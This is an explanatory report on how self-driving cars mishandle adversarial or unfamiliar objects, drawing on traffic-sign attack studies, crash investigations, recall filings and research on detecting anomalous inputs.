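The results on the cars suggest that the segments are far from independent. Every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three. The failures aren't evidence either way, because a weak attack would fail every time whether or not the segments were independent. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, which gives 13 segments if it needs a second to store a sign. If the segments were independent and x = 90%, a hiding attack would succeed in about a quarter of runs, and the chance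 of three successes in a row would be below 2%. More likely, the two designs that succeeded happened to suit C2's software and worked at almost every distance.

The slow speed may also have made the test unusually hard for the attacker. Under the same assumptions, a hiding attack with x = 90% has a 79% chance of success by the formula at 30 mph, where the car passes through only two or three segments. The 6.67% figure may therefore be too low for normal traffic, although nobody has repeated the test at that speed.

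Memory does not explain which cars resisted the attacks either. C1 did not have it and still recognised the stop sign in all 18 attacked runs, whereas C2 had it and was the only car that an attack defeated. This may be partly due to how the researchers measured success, since an attack seems to have counted as a failure if the stop sign appeared at any point before the line, with or without memory. But differences between the cars' software and the two public detectors probably matter at least as much. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as one potential major factor.

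### False signs on real cars

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so their figures for false signs come from academic models and the formula. For the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, they estimate that a false stop sign would succeed 87.6% of the time on the model used to create it and 64.2% on six others. Their estimates for the hiding attack from the same paper are 45.1% and 12.4%. Without the adjustment for memory, the hiding attack had the higher success rate in both settings. The reversal is plausible, but its size depends on the same doubtful assumption of independence.

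If memory makes it this easy to get false signs recognized, attackers gain little from more elaborate designs. *Seeing isn't Believing* introduced a pattern with a small false sign inside a larger one, to work both close up and far away. When Wang and colleagues added this pattern to RP2, the average success rate per frame rose by 22 percentage points, but the estimated success rate with memory rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

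Other researchers have shown false signs to real cars. In the 2024 test on a Tesla Model 3, 8 of the 11 printed images worked, so the 73% success rate rests on a small sample. The researchers chose those 11 because they scored well on public detectors, and they found the images less reliable at other distances. They informed Tesla before publishing but report no reply.

The DiffSign images of November 2025 provide stronger evidence, because Ma and colleagues repeated each test. They used two cars from unnamed leading brands. One could not recognise stop signs, so they mainly tried to trigger a false 5 km/h limit. They also tried a false "children crossing" sign on another car. They placed the images directly ahead of the car or off to the side and drove past ten times in each set-up, on a sunny afternoon, while a researcher in the back seat watched the displays. After each run, they moved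 the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a success could not carry over into the next run.

The false sign appeared in 97% of runs. Outdoors, the images worked on academic models in 83.3% of frames, and one would expect a higher rate per run if a single detection is enough. Ma and colleagues argue that memory would also raise the night-time rate for false stop signs from 47.8% of frames to 100% on a real car, but they did not test the cars at night. They also recorded only what the cars displayed. The unnecessary stops happened in a simulator, so it is unknown whether either car would have slowed down. Ma and colleagues hid the brands' identifying features because of their disclosure to the manufacturers. Wang and colleagues also informed the makers of all four of their cars, and agreed not to reveal which model was which. Neither paper reports that a manufacturer has fixed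 the problem.

Along with the projected signs that worked on a Mobileye unit and a Tesla, these tests suggest that production cars are easier to attack with a false sign than by hiding a real one. Memory would produce this pattern, but there are other possible reasons. DiffSign is newer than the three hiding attacks, the tests used different cars, and researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works. To separate these causes, someone would have to test hiding and false-sign versions of the same attack on the same cars.

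Attackers may not need to leave anything visible on a sign. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that uses near-infrared light, which people cannot see but many cameras can. Its moving lights merge into a picture through persistence of vision, and the attacker can change or trigger the picture remotely. The researchers report high success rates on 12 sign-recognition models, using two signs at distances of up to 20 metres. On a production car, the result would depend partly on how much infrared light the camera filters out.

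## What happens when a vehicle meets an object it was not trained on?

A false sign can make a car brake unnecessarily, but when the software handles a real object badly, the car may brake too late or not at all. Crash investigations and recall filings show four ways that cars fail to brake in time for real objects.

| What the software does | What the planner receives | Effect on the reaction | Documented case |
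|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the object | An apparently clear road | No reaction until a sensor picks up something else | Zoox robotaxi in heavy smoke |
| Detects the object but assigns the wrong class or properties | An object that seems harmless or about to move away | The car keeps going until it is too close | Waymo robotaxi and a utility pole |
| Keeps changing the object's class | A path that starts afresh with each change | The car learns too late that their paths will cross | Uber test car in Tempe |
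| Recognises the hazard but chooses the wrong response | A correct warning | The car slows or stops, then drives on | Waymo robotaxi on a flooded road |

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an object was missing from a company's training data or rare in it, so these cases include some ordinary objects, such as a wooden pole.

Much of the evidence comes from Part 573 reports, which companies file to notify NHTSA of a recall. Waymo's reports therefore contain the company's own account of its errors.

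### Smoke and lorries that went undetected

On 20 June 2026, a robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, entered a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked with cones. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed out with guidance from an employee, according to *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (Barmann, 2026). Zoox recalled its whole fleet in July because the software "may fail to detect heavy smoke". Barmann mentions no injuries.

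Smoke has no fixed outline, so a detector that draws boxes around objects is poorly suited to it. Smoke may hide firefighters, hoses and vehicles, which are more dangerous to hit than the smoke itself. A car that doesn't detect the smoke may not slow down until its sensors detect what is inside, and by then the car may be only a few metres away.

Lorries are common on roads, but Tesla's Autopilot has failed to detect them when they were in an unusual position. In May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing a road near Williston, Florida. A Model 3 did the same in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Both drivers died. After the first crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, so the car neither warned the driver nor braked. Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot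 nor the driver detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky.

In June 2020, a Model 3 hit an overturned lorry lying across a motorway in Taiwan. The driver was unhurt and told police that Autopilot was on. This is weaker evidence than the Florida investigation, but the visual problem is similar. A camera normally sees the back of a lorry, with its wheels and lights, but the side of a trailer or the roof of an overturned lorry is mostly a large blank surface. Radar does not always help because some systems discount strong reflections from stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges and overhead signs.

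### Objects that the software misjudged

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that all had to be present for such a crash. The first was that the pole stood within the road and the map had no hard edge separating it from the drivable surface. The perception software had also given the pole a low "damage score", the pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

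Waymo does not define the damage score in the report, but its name suggests that it estimates the harm a collision with the object would cause. A car needs such an estimate to avoid braking for harmless objects such as paper bags. But if the score is too low, the planner can treat a solid pole as safe to hit.

The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score* describes the alley's poles as standing at street level within yellow lines. Most poles stand behind a kerb, where the map's road edge keeps the car away from them whatever their damage score. The map may therefore have hidden the problem of the low score until a car met a pole without such an edge. Waymo raised the score with new software and added hard edges around poles to the map.

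Even when the software recognises a vehicle, it can misjudge where the vehicle will go. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight in a turning lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo robotaxi came from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

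According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo's software may have incorrectly predicted a towed vehicle's motion when the vehicle's rearmost axle was steered sharply and it did not follow directly behind the one towing it. Waymo does not say which path the software predicted. One plausible explanation is that the software predicted the towed pickup would go where its wheels pointed, as a vehicle under its own power would. That prediction could have led the planner to treat the lane as about to clear.

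Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare. Waymo (2024) also reported that its cars had by then driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver. But a rare object can cause more than one error. Both cars used software with the same weakness, so the second was likely to repeat the first one's mistake. A human driver behind the first car might have judged the object differently.

Volvo's animal detection system had trouble judging the distance to kangaroos during tests in Australia. In 2017, David Pickett, the company's technical manager there, told the broadcaster ABC that the system used the ground as a reference, so a hopping kangaroo seemed farther away in mid-air and closer when it landed.

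Simple geometry explains the effect. A camera can estimate distance from the point where an animal's feet appear to touch the road. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, and a kangaroo is 20 metres ahead with its feet half a metre in the air. The line from the camera through its feet reaches the road at:

apparent distance = 20 × 1.5 / (1.5 − 0.5) = 30 metres

When the kangaroo lands, its apparent distance drops from 30 metres to 20 in a fraction of a second, although the animal may have barely moved towards the car. Software that relies on the first estimate brakes too late, and software that calculates speed from both estimates can get the speed very wrong. Deer and moose on flat ground cause less trouble because they usually have at least one foot on the road.

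### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had cameras, radar and lidar, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline based on the car's data.

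Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). She became visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact. The other sensors therefore gave the software more than three extra seconds, but it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and an assumed goal that depended on its class. It usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

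Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the tracking history. Speed and direction can't be calculated from a single position, so each change made a moving person look like a new, stationary object. The table shows how this affected the prediction.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | Radar estimated a speed |
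| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar treated her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | The new class had no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | The class stayed the same, so history was available |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane | Each change erased the history |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | The new class had no history |
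| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | History was available again |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The car planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead | Steering around her was no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead | An alarm sounded, and the software began a gradual slowdown |

The changes of class were only part of the problem, because the software also assigned the woman the wrong goal. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, it kept her class as "bicycle" and had some tracking history, but it still predicted that she would move along the left lane. Uber had not designed the system to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had done so continuously, it might have predicted from her speed that she would cross.

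People crossing the road there were an edge case for the software, but they were not rare. Operators told NTSB investigators that they routinely came across jaywalking pedestrians during tests.

The error delayed braking until the car could no longer stop in time. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Under those limits, a car at this speed needs about 42 metres to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds beforehand, so a correct prediction then would have left just enough room to stop. When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

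Even then, the car did not brake at once. When avoiding a collision required braking beyond the limits, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. Designers raise confidence thresholds out of the same concern.

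After the delay, the software could brake as hard as the limits permitted, but only if this would prevent the collision. If a crash was unavoidable, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. The car was still travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when the operator began to steer, 0.02 seconds before impact.

Removing the delay alone would have helped only slightly. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within the original limits, it would have hit at about 35 mph (56 km/h). Uber later allowed braking to build up faster, at up to 20 m/s³. With that change and the same maximum braking force, the speed at impact would have been about 23 mph (37 km/h). These are rough estimates that leave out any delay in the brakes themselves.

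The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's classification changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's safety systems on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This result supports the explanation of the crash, but it does not show how well the new software would handle an object that nobody had anticipated, because the engineers already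 knew what the test scene contained.

### Hazards that the software recognised

A car can recognize a hazard and still respond wrongly, so better recognition is not enough. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio, Texas. Nobody was hurt.

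Waymo does not explain why the car kept going. The software may have underestimated the depth, which is hard to judge from the surface of muddy water. It may also have rated stopping on a fast road as the greater risk, because another vehicle could hit the car from behind. Methods that flag unfamiliar input would probably have helped little, because the software had already detected the potential danger. While Waymo developed a permanent remedy, it restricted where and when its cars could drive if flooding was likely.

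US drivers must usually stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes an error in which its cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then moved off before the bus had finished its stop.

The software had a rule to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The rule caused no such error until August 2025, when Waymo released a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified its own car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way. The error came from the new method's effect on an existing rule, not from an unfamiliar object.

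Waymo released a corrective update in November 2025, but it may not have solved the wider problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

In another case, the car obeyed an instruction but apparently did not retain it for long enough. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped at a hand signal from one of the police officers directing traffic at a junction. Cross traffic then hid the officer, and the junction appeared clear. The car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* probably describes the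 same collision, and places it in Austin, Texas, at 8 mph (13 km/h), with no reported injuries.

Three of the four production cars that Wang and colleagues tested kept a hidden traffic sign in memory for at least a minute. An officer's signal is harder to store because the officer may cancel it seconds later, possibly while a lorry blocks the camera's view. If the car drops the signal too soon, it drives into cross traffic, and if it keeps the signal too long, it blocks the junction. The Straits Times reports that Waymo finished updating its software for this on 6 November.

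### When recognition and response both fail

Some recalls do not fit clearly into one of the four categories. Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars had at least 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes them to how the software detected the object or how it responded, but does not say how many collisions had each cause.

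A car may fail to detect a chain across a driveway because the chain covers few pixels, reflects few lidar pulses and leaves most of the view behind it open. It may also detect a gate correctly but expect it to open, or misjudge how far the gate extends. Waymo reports that its new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of collisions with such barriers, but gives no figures.

Waymo issued a recall in June 2026 after its vehicles entered freeway construction zones. In April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones because they did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the vehicles in the May events wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone,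 or both.

Better perception can help a car recognise a row of cones as a closure, but if the car recognises the closure and still crosses it to avoid a slow lorry, its priorities need to change. Waymo changed both perception and priorities, and it also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Slowing down gives the car more time when the classification is uncertain, even if it turns out to be wrong.

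After these changes, Waymo's cars were still involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California barred the company from its freeways because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the US and issued another recall, for which it was still developing a remedy.

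One of the November incidents involved a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. A Waymo tried to pass the police and briefly drove on the shoulder. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that human drivers who have never seen this manoeuvre tend to stay behind the police car. They can infer what the police want without knowing the procedure. Software can recognise every vehicle in the scene and still treat the police car as a slow obstacle to overtake.

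Hogan expects developers to encounter and solve such situations one at a time. That approach worked for a specific fault such as the one involving the utility pole, judging by the public record. It seems less promising for closed lanes, because similar incidents continued after a recall aimed at construction zones.

### What the recall figures can and cannot show

The table gives the size of each Waymo recall and the events that the company or press reports linked to it.

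| Recall | Vehicles | Reported events | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, February 2024 | 444 | 2 collisions | None |
| Utility pole, June 2024 | 672 | 1 collision | None |
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions | None |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | None |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 car swept away | None |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries into construction zones | None mentioned |
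| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents, no collisions | None |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Probably none |

Waymo's cars share software, so one car's error can lead to a recall of every car with the affected version. The number of vehicles recalled therefore doesn't measure how serious a fault is. In each of the six recall filings from February 2024 to July 2026, the company reported that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. The increase from 444 to 4,488 vehicles mostly reflects a larger fleet.

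The absence of reported injuries is weak evidence that the errors were harmless. Several cars were empty or moving slowly. When a car enters a construction zone at speed, whether it hits a worker can depend on chance, and a single such crash would greatly change the injury record.

Like the owner videos of false stops, the filings record errors but not the total number of encounters, so they cannot show how often Waymo's cars handle unusual objects well. The 16 collisions reported over two years would mean a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if the fleet met 16,000 chains and gates in that time, or 1 in 100,000 if it met 1.6 million. Waymo provided more than half a million trips a week by May 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, but that figure does not show how many of those trips passed a gate, a flood or a towed pickup.

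The number of errors is also uncertain, because a car that passes too close to a hazard without hitting it may leave no trace outside the company's records. NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation after a media report of a single incident. Waymo later traced the behaviour behind its recall to an earlier event it had found through its own monitoring.

The filings also give limited information about causes. The form has a field for the cause, but in all six filings it is blank or marked "not reported". The explanations come from Waymo's descriptions of the defects, where phrases such as "and/or" make it unclear how many errors began in perception.

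Overall crash rates don't show how well a car handles unusual objects. The Straits Times reports Waymo's claim that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Even if that is correct, the average mostly reflects ordinary traffic, so a car could mishandle most of the towed pickups it met and still have an excellent record. To measure how well its cars handle unusual objects, Waymo would have to search its driving logs for all encounters with them, including those in which nothing went wrong.

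## Can a vision system detect that it does not know what it sees?

A vision system can often detect that it does not know what it sees, but the methods still raise too many false alarms for a car to brake at each one. Most of them compute an anomaly score, a number that should be high when the input is unlike the training data. On the road, a high score could indicate that the car's other software may be wrong. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) also suggests running such a detector over recorded drives to find unusual scenes. Waymo could search its driving logs this way for towed pickups or chains.

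### Scores from a classifier's output

The simplest anomaly score is one minus the highest softmax confidence. Its weakness is that softmax uses only the differences between a classifier's raw scores, not their overall size. Suppose a classifier for stop, no entry and yield signs computes raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for one image, and 12.0, 11.0 and 10.5 for another. Both images get confidences of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and therefore the same anomaly score of 0.37, although the second produced a much stronger response for every class.

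Two other scores keep this information. One is the highest raw score, with a minus sign so that weak responses count as more anomalous. The other is the energy, which combines all the raw scores:

energy = −ln(sum of exp(score of i) over all classes)

For the first image, the exponentials add up to about 11.76, and the natural logarithm of 11.76 is 2.46. Adding ten to every raw score adds ten to the logarithm, so the second image gets 12.46.

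| Anomaly score | Raw scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 | Raw scores 12.0, 11.0, 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the highest confidence | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Minus the highest raw score | −2.0 | −12.0 |
| Energy | −2.46 | −12.46 |

A system that flags any energy above −7 would flag the first image and accept the second. No threshold on confidence could separate them.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, derive the relationship between the two kinds of score:

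ln(highest confidence) = energy + highest raw score

For the two images, this gives −2.46 + 2.0 and −12.46 + 12.0, both equal to −0.46. Familiar images tend to have a lower energy and a higher top score, so adding the two cancels much of the difference that would help a detector separate them from unfamiliar images. In one real example, a network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle gave a familiar image a confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99. Their energies were much further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

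Liu and colleagues then tested the scores on six collections of unfamiliar images. They set each threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of the familiar images. The detector accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images on average when it used the confidence score, and 33% when it used the energy score. The improvement varied a lot between collections. The share accepted fell from 59% to 53% for close-ups of textures, and from 31% to 8% for one set of cropped scenes.

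Energy has weaknesses too. Ordinary training does not guarantee that familiar images get high raw scores, because the training penalty also depends only on the differences between scores. Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless tends to lower the energy of familiar images, and their results support this. Energy can also be misleading when classes tie. Raw scores of 2.0 for all three signs give an energy of −3.10, which makes the image seem more familiar than the first image in the table, even though the classifier cannot tell which sign it shows.

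### Distance from known examples

Before it computes the raw scores, a network converts the image into a long list of numbers called features. A detector can measure how far these features are from those of the training images. In a simple version, it takes the average and the spread (standard deviation) of each feature for each known class, then computes:

distance² = sum over all features of ((feature − class average) / class spread)²

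The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class, computed by dividing each feature's gap from the class average by the class's spread on that feature, then squaring and adding the results. Suppose stop signs have an average of 5 and a spread of 0.5 on one feature. A logo with a value of 8 is six spreads away, which adds 36 to the sum. If the spread were 3, the same gap would add only 1. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to features that vary together. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes its assumption that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

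The distance to a class average can be wrong if the features in that class are not spread out in the way the method assumes. A change in appearance can also move the features of familiar objects away from their class averages. For example, the features of wet cobblestones may be far from those of dry asphalt, even though both are road.

### Training with sample outliers

A developer can also show the network examples of unfamiliar images during training. In an older technique, outlier exposure, the network learns to give every class the same confidence when it processes an outlier. Energy-based training instead separates the energies of the two groups directly, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains. Liu and colleagues add this penalty to the usual training goal:

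penalty = average of max(0, energy of familiar image − a)² + average of max(0, b − energy of outlier)²

The developer chooses the limits a and b. If a is −10 and b is −4, a real sign with an energy of −12.46 adds no penalty. An outlier with an energy of −7 is three below its limit, b, and contributes a penalty of 3² = 9 to the average, so training raises its energy.

With this training, the detector accepted 3.3% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure and 33% for energy without outliers. The outliers came from a huge collection of small web images, excluding any that also appeared in the familiar set. The training images therefore covered a wide range of things, and the detector may do worse on an object unlike any of them, which is the case that matters most on the road.

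### Finding the unfamiliar part of a street scene

A street image is usually familiar except for one small region, so a single score for the whole image is of little use. Semantic segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel, and an anomaly detector can score each pixel in the same way. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, start from the simplest score:

anomaly score of a pixel = 1 − highest confidence at that pixel

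The resulting map should be bright over a mattress and dark over the road. But segmentation networks can be as overconfident as sign classifiers. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) includes an image of a tiger that a network labelled as a person with high confidence.

Researchers mainly compare such detectors on three benchmarks, two of which have several parts. Most detectors start from a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes with 19 standard classes, so "unfamiliar" usually means outside those 19.

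| Test set | Images | Unfamiliar objects | Area that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 2,104 frames from 112 stereo videos | 37 types of obstacle on real roads | Road and obstacles |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | Animals, furniture, aircraft and other objects pasted into Cityscapes images | Most of the image |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 | Obstacles from Lost and Found, with new labels | Most of the image |
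| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 | 26 types in photographs from the web | Most of the image |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 | 31 types on real roads | Road only |

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first of these sets, to test the detection of lost cargo. Its videos show pallets, balls and other obstacles in 13 street settings, and nine of the objects in the test videos do not appear in the training videos. The original labels treat children and bicycles as hazards, although Cityscapes includes both, so Blum and colleagues removed the sequences containing them when they built Fishyscapes. They also labelled the background as well as the road.

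Pasting objects into street images is an easy way to create varied tests, but a detector may learn to find traces of the pasting instead of the unfamiliar object. To make such traces harder to detect, Blum and colleagues matched the objects' appearance to the street images. They also compared the results with those on real obstacles. They keep the test images secret, and for another set they pasted in new objects from the web every three months so that nobody could tune a method to a fixed list.

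*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs. Each image in its anomaly track shows a different scene, while Lost and Found contains many similar frames from the same videos. Its obstacle track includes snow and darkness, and defines an obstacle as anything on the road that a car should not drive over. This definition avoids arguments about whether a rickshaw, for example, is an unfamiliar object or a kind of car.

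### Early and recent results

The benchmarks use two main measures. The first is average precision, calculated here over pixels instead of signs. Random guessing scores 0.3% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, because about 0.3% of the pixels belong to obstacles. The second is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of familiar pixels flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

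Each cell in the table gives average precision followed by the false-alarm rate. The early results come from Blum and colleagues and from Chan and colleagues, and the recent ones from Mu and colleagues' comparison.

| Test set | Highest confidence, early test | Best average precision, early test | Best average precision, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 12.9% / 39.8% | 62.1% / 17.4% | 98.0% / 0.04% (LARAD) |
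| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 1.8% / 44.8% | 34.3% / 47.4% | 93.6% / 0.54% (PixOOD) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly | 28.0% / 72.0% | 85.5% / 15.0% | 96.6% / 2.51% (LARAD) |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle | 15.7% / 16.6% | 85.1% / 0.8% | 94.5% / 0.05% (OoDDINO) |

In 2019, Blum and colleagues found that adding anomaly detection often made a network worse at segmenting ordinary street scenes. Retraining with a class for unknown regions cut the overlap between predicted and true regions from 80.3% to 70.4%. Methods that measured density in feature space avoided this loss because they left the network unchanged, but their results depended heavily on how the images looked. In 2021, the best method on both tracks of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark used sample outliers in training.

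LARAD combines several of these ideas. It leaves the segmentation network unchanged and passes a map of low-confidence pixels to a small additional branch. The branch identifies which low-confidence areas form an unfamiliar object, based on the areas themselves and their surroundings.

Mu and colleagues designed this branch because many earlier methods mainly respond to unusual textures. A traffic cone that is normal at the roadside becomes an obstacle in the middle of a lane, though its texture is the same. They pasted familiar background objects from Cityscapes onto the road and removed implausible results by hand, which left more than 6,000 training images. Adding these images modestly raised average precision on another test set, RoadAnomaly, from 92.1% to 94.1%. RoadAnomaly does not specifically test detection of familiar objects in the wrong place.

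No method is best on every benchmark. PixOOD leads on Fishyscapes Lost & Found but has a false-alarm rate of 54% on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track. LARAD has the opposite problem, with an average precision of only 77.8% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the small, isolated obstacles in that set, which give the method little layout information to use. These methods are also most needed for small obstacles, because large ones are easier to detect by other means.

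Results from different papers are hard to compare, even on a test set with the same name. For the highest-confidence method on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, Blum and colleagues report an average precision of 1.8%, while *OoDDINO* (2025) lists 40.3%. Both use the same formula, so the difference must come from the underlying network, the choice of images or the evaluation. Some of the apparent progress since 2019 may therefore have little to do with better anomaly scores.

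The tests also cover a narrow range of conditions. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for this and introduces one with more varied weather, scenes and objects. Chan and colleagues recorded 85 additional images at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their experiments because they differed too much from the rest.

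### From pixels to alarms per minute

A false-alarm rate of 0.05% is a share of pixels, so even a rate this low can produce several false detections in one image. LARAD's rate on the obstacle track is 0.07% of the road area. In a two-megapixel image in which the road fills 39% of the frame, that is about 570 pixels. They could form one patch, or eleven patches of about 50 pixels, the smallest size that the benchmark counts.

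Chan and colleagues also counted whole regions, which are closer to what a driver would call an alarm. A region was false if at most a quarter of it lay on an obstacle. On the obstacle track, the best early method produced 151 false regions in 327 images, or 0.46 per image. It also missed 136 of the 388 obstacles, even under the most lenient matching rule.

At 30 camera images a second, 0.46 false regions per image comes to about 830 a minute. Most of these would be repeat detections of the same patch of road. The car would get about 28 separate false alarms a minute if each patch stayed in view for one second, or about three if each stayed for ten seconds.

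These figures are rough because the researchers chose the test images for their obstacles and unusual surfaces, and ordinary roads might cause fewer alarms. Newer methods also flag fewer pixels. The early method's rate was 0.8%, about 11 times LARAD's. If the number of false regions fell in proportion, 28 alarms a minute would become two or three, which is still far too many for a system that brakes at each one.

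Mu and colleagues show LARAD still making errors on a carriage and on distant mountains, neither of which had appeared in the training scenes. The mountains are easy to filter out because they are not on the road, but an unfamiliar road surface would be harder to filter out.

### Detecting obstacles without naming them

A car can also avoid an object without knowing what it is, or even that it is unusual, if it can measure that something is standing in its path. Stereo cameras do this by comparing two views. A nearby point shifts more between the left and right images than a distant one:

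shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × distance between the cameras / distance to the point

Pinggera and colleagues used two cameras 21 cm apart with a focal length of 2,300 pixels. A point 20 metres away shifts by about 24 pixels between the two images, and a point 50 metres away shifts by about 10. A one-pixel error in this shift therefore changes the estimated distance by about one metre at 20 metres and by about six metres at 50 metres.

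Their method divides the image into small patches and tests two explanations for each. In one, the patch is part of a surface that lies roughly flat, like a road. In the other, it belongs to a surface that stands up, like the side of a box. The method calculates how well each explanation accounts for the differences between the two images, and reports an obstacle if:

ln(likelihood of upright surface) − ln(likelihood of flat surface) > threshold

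The method needs no list of objects, so a wardrobe and a tree stump are equally easy to detect if they have the same shape and enough texture. It found obstacles as low as 5 cm at a distance of 20 metres with few false alarms, and processed up to 20 image pairs a second. A 5 cm obstacle is about six pixels tall at that distance but only about two pixels tall at 50 metres, which leaves very little to measure.

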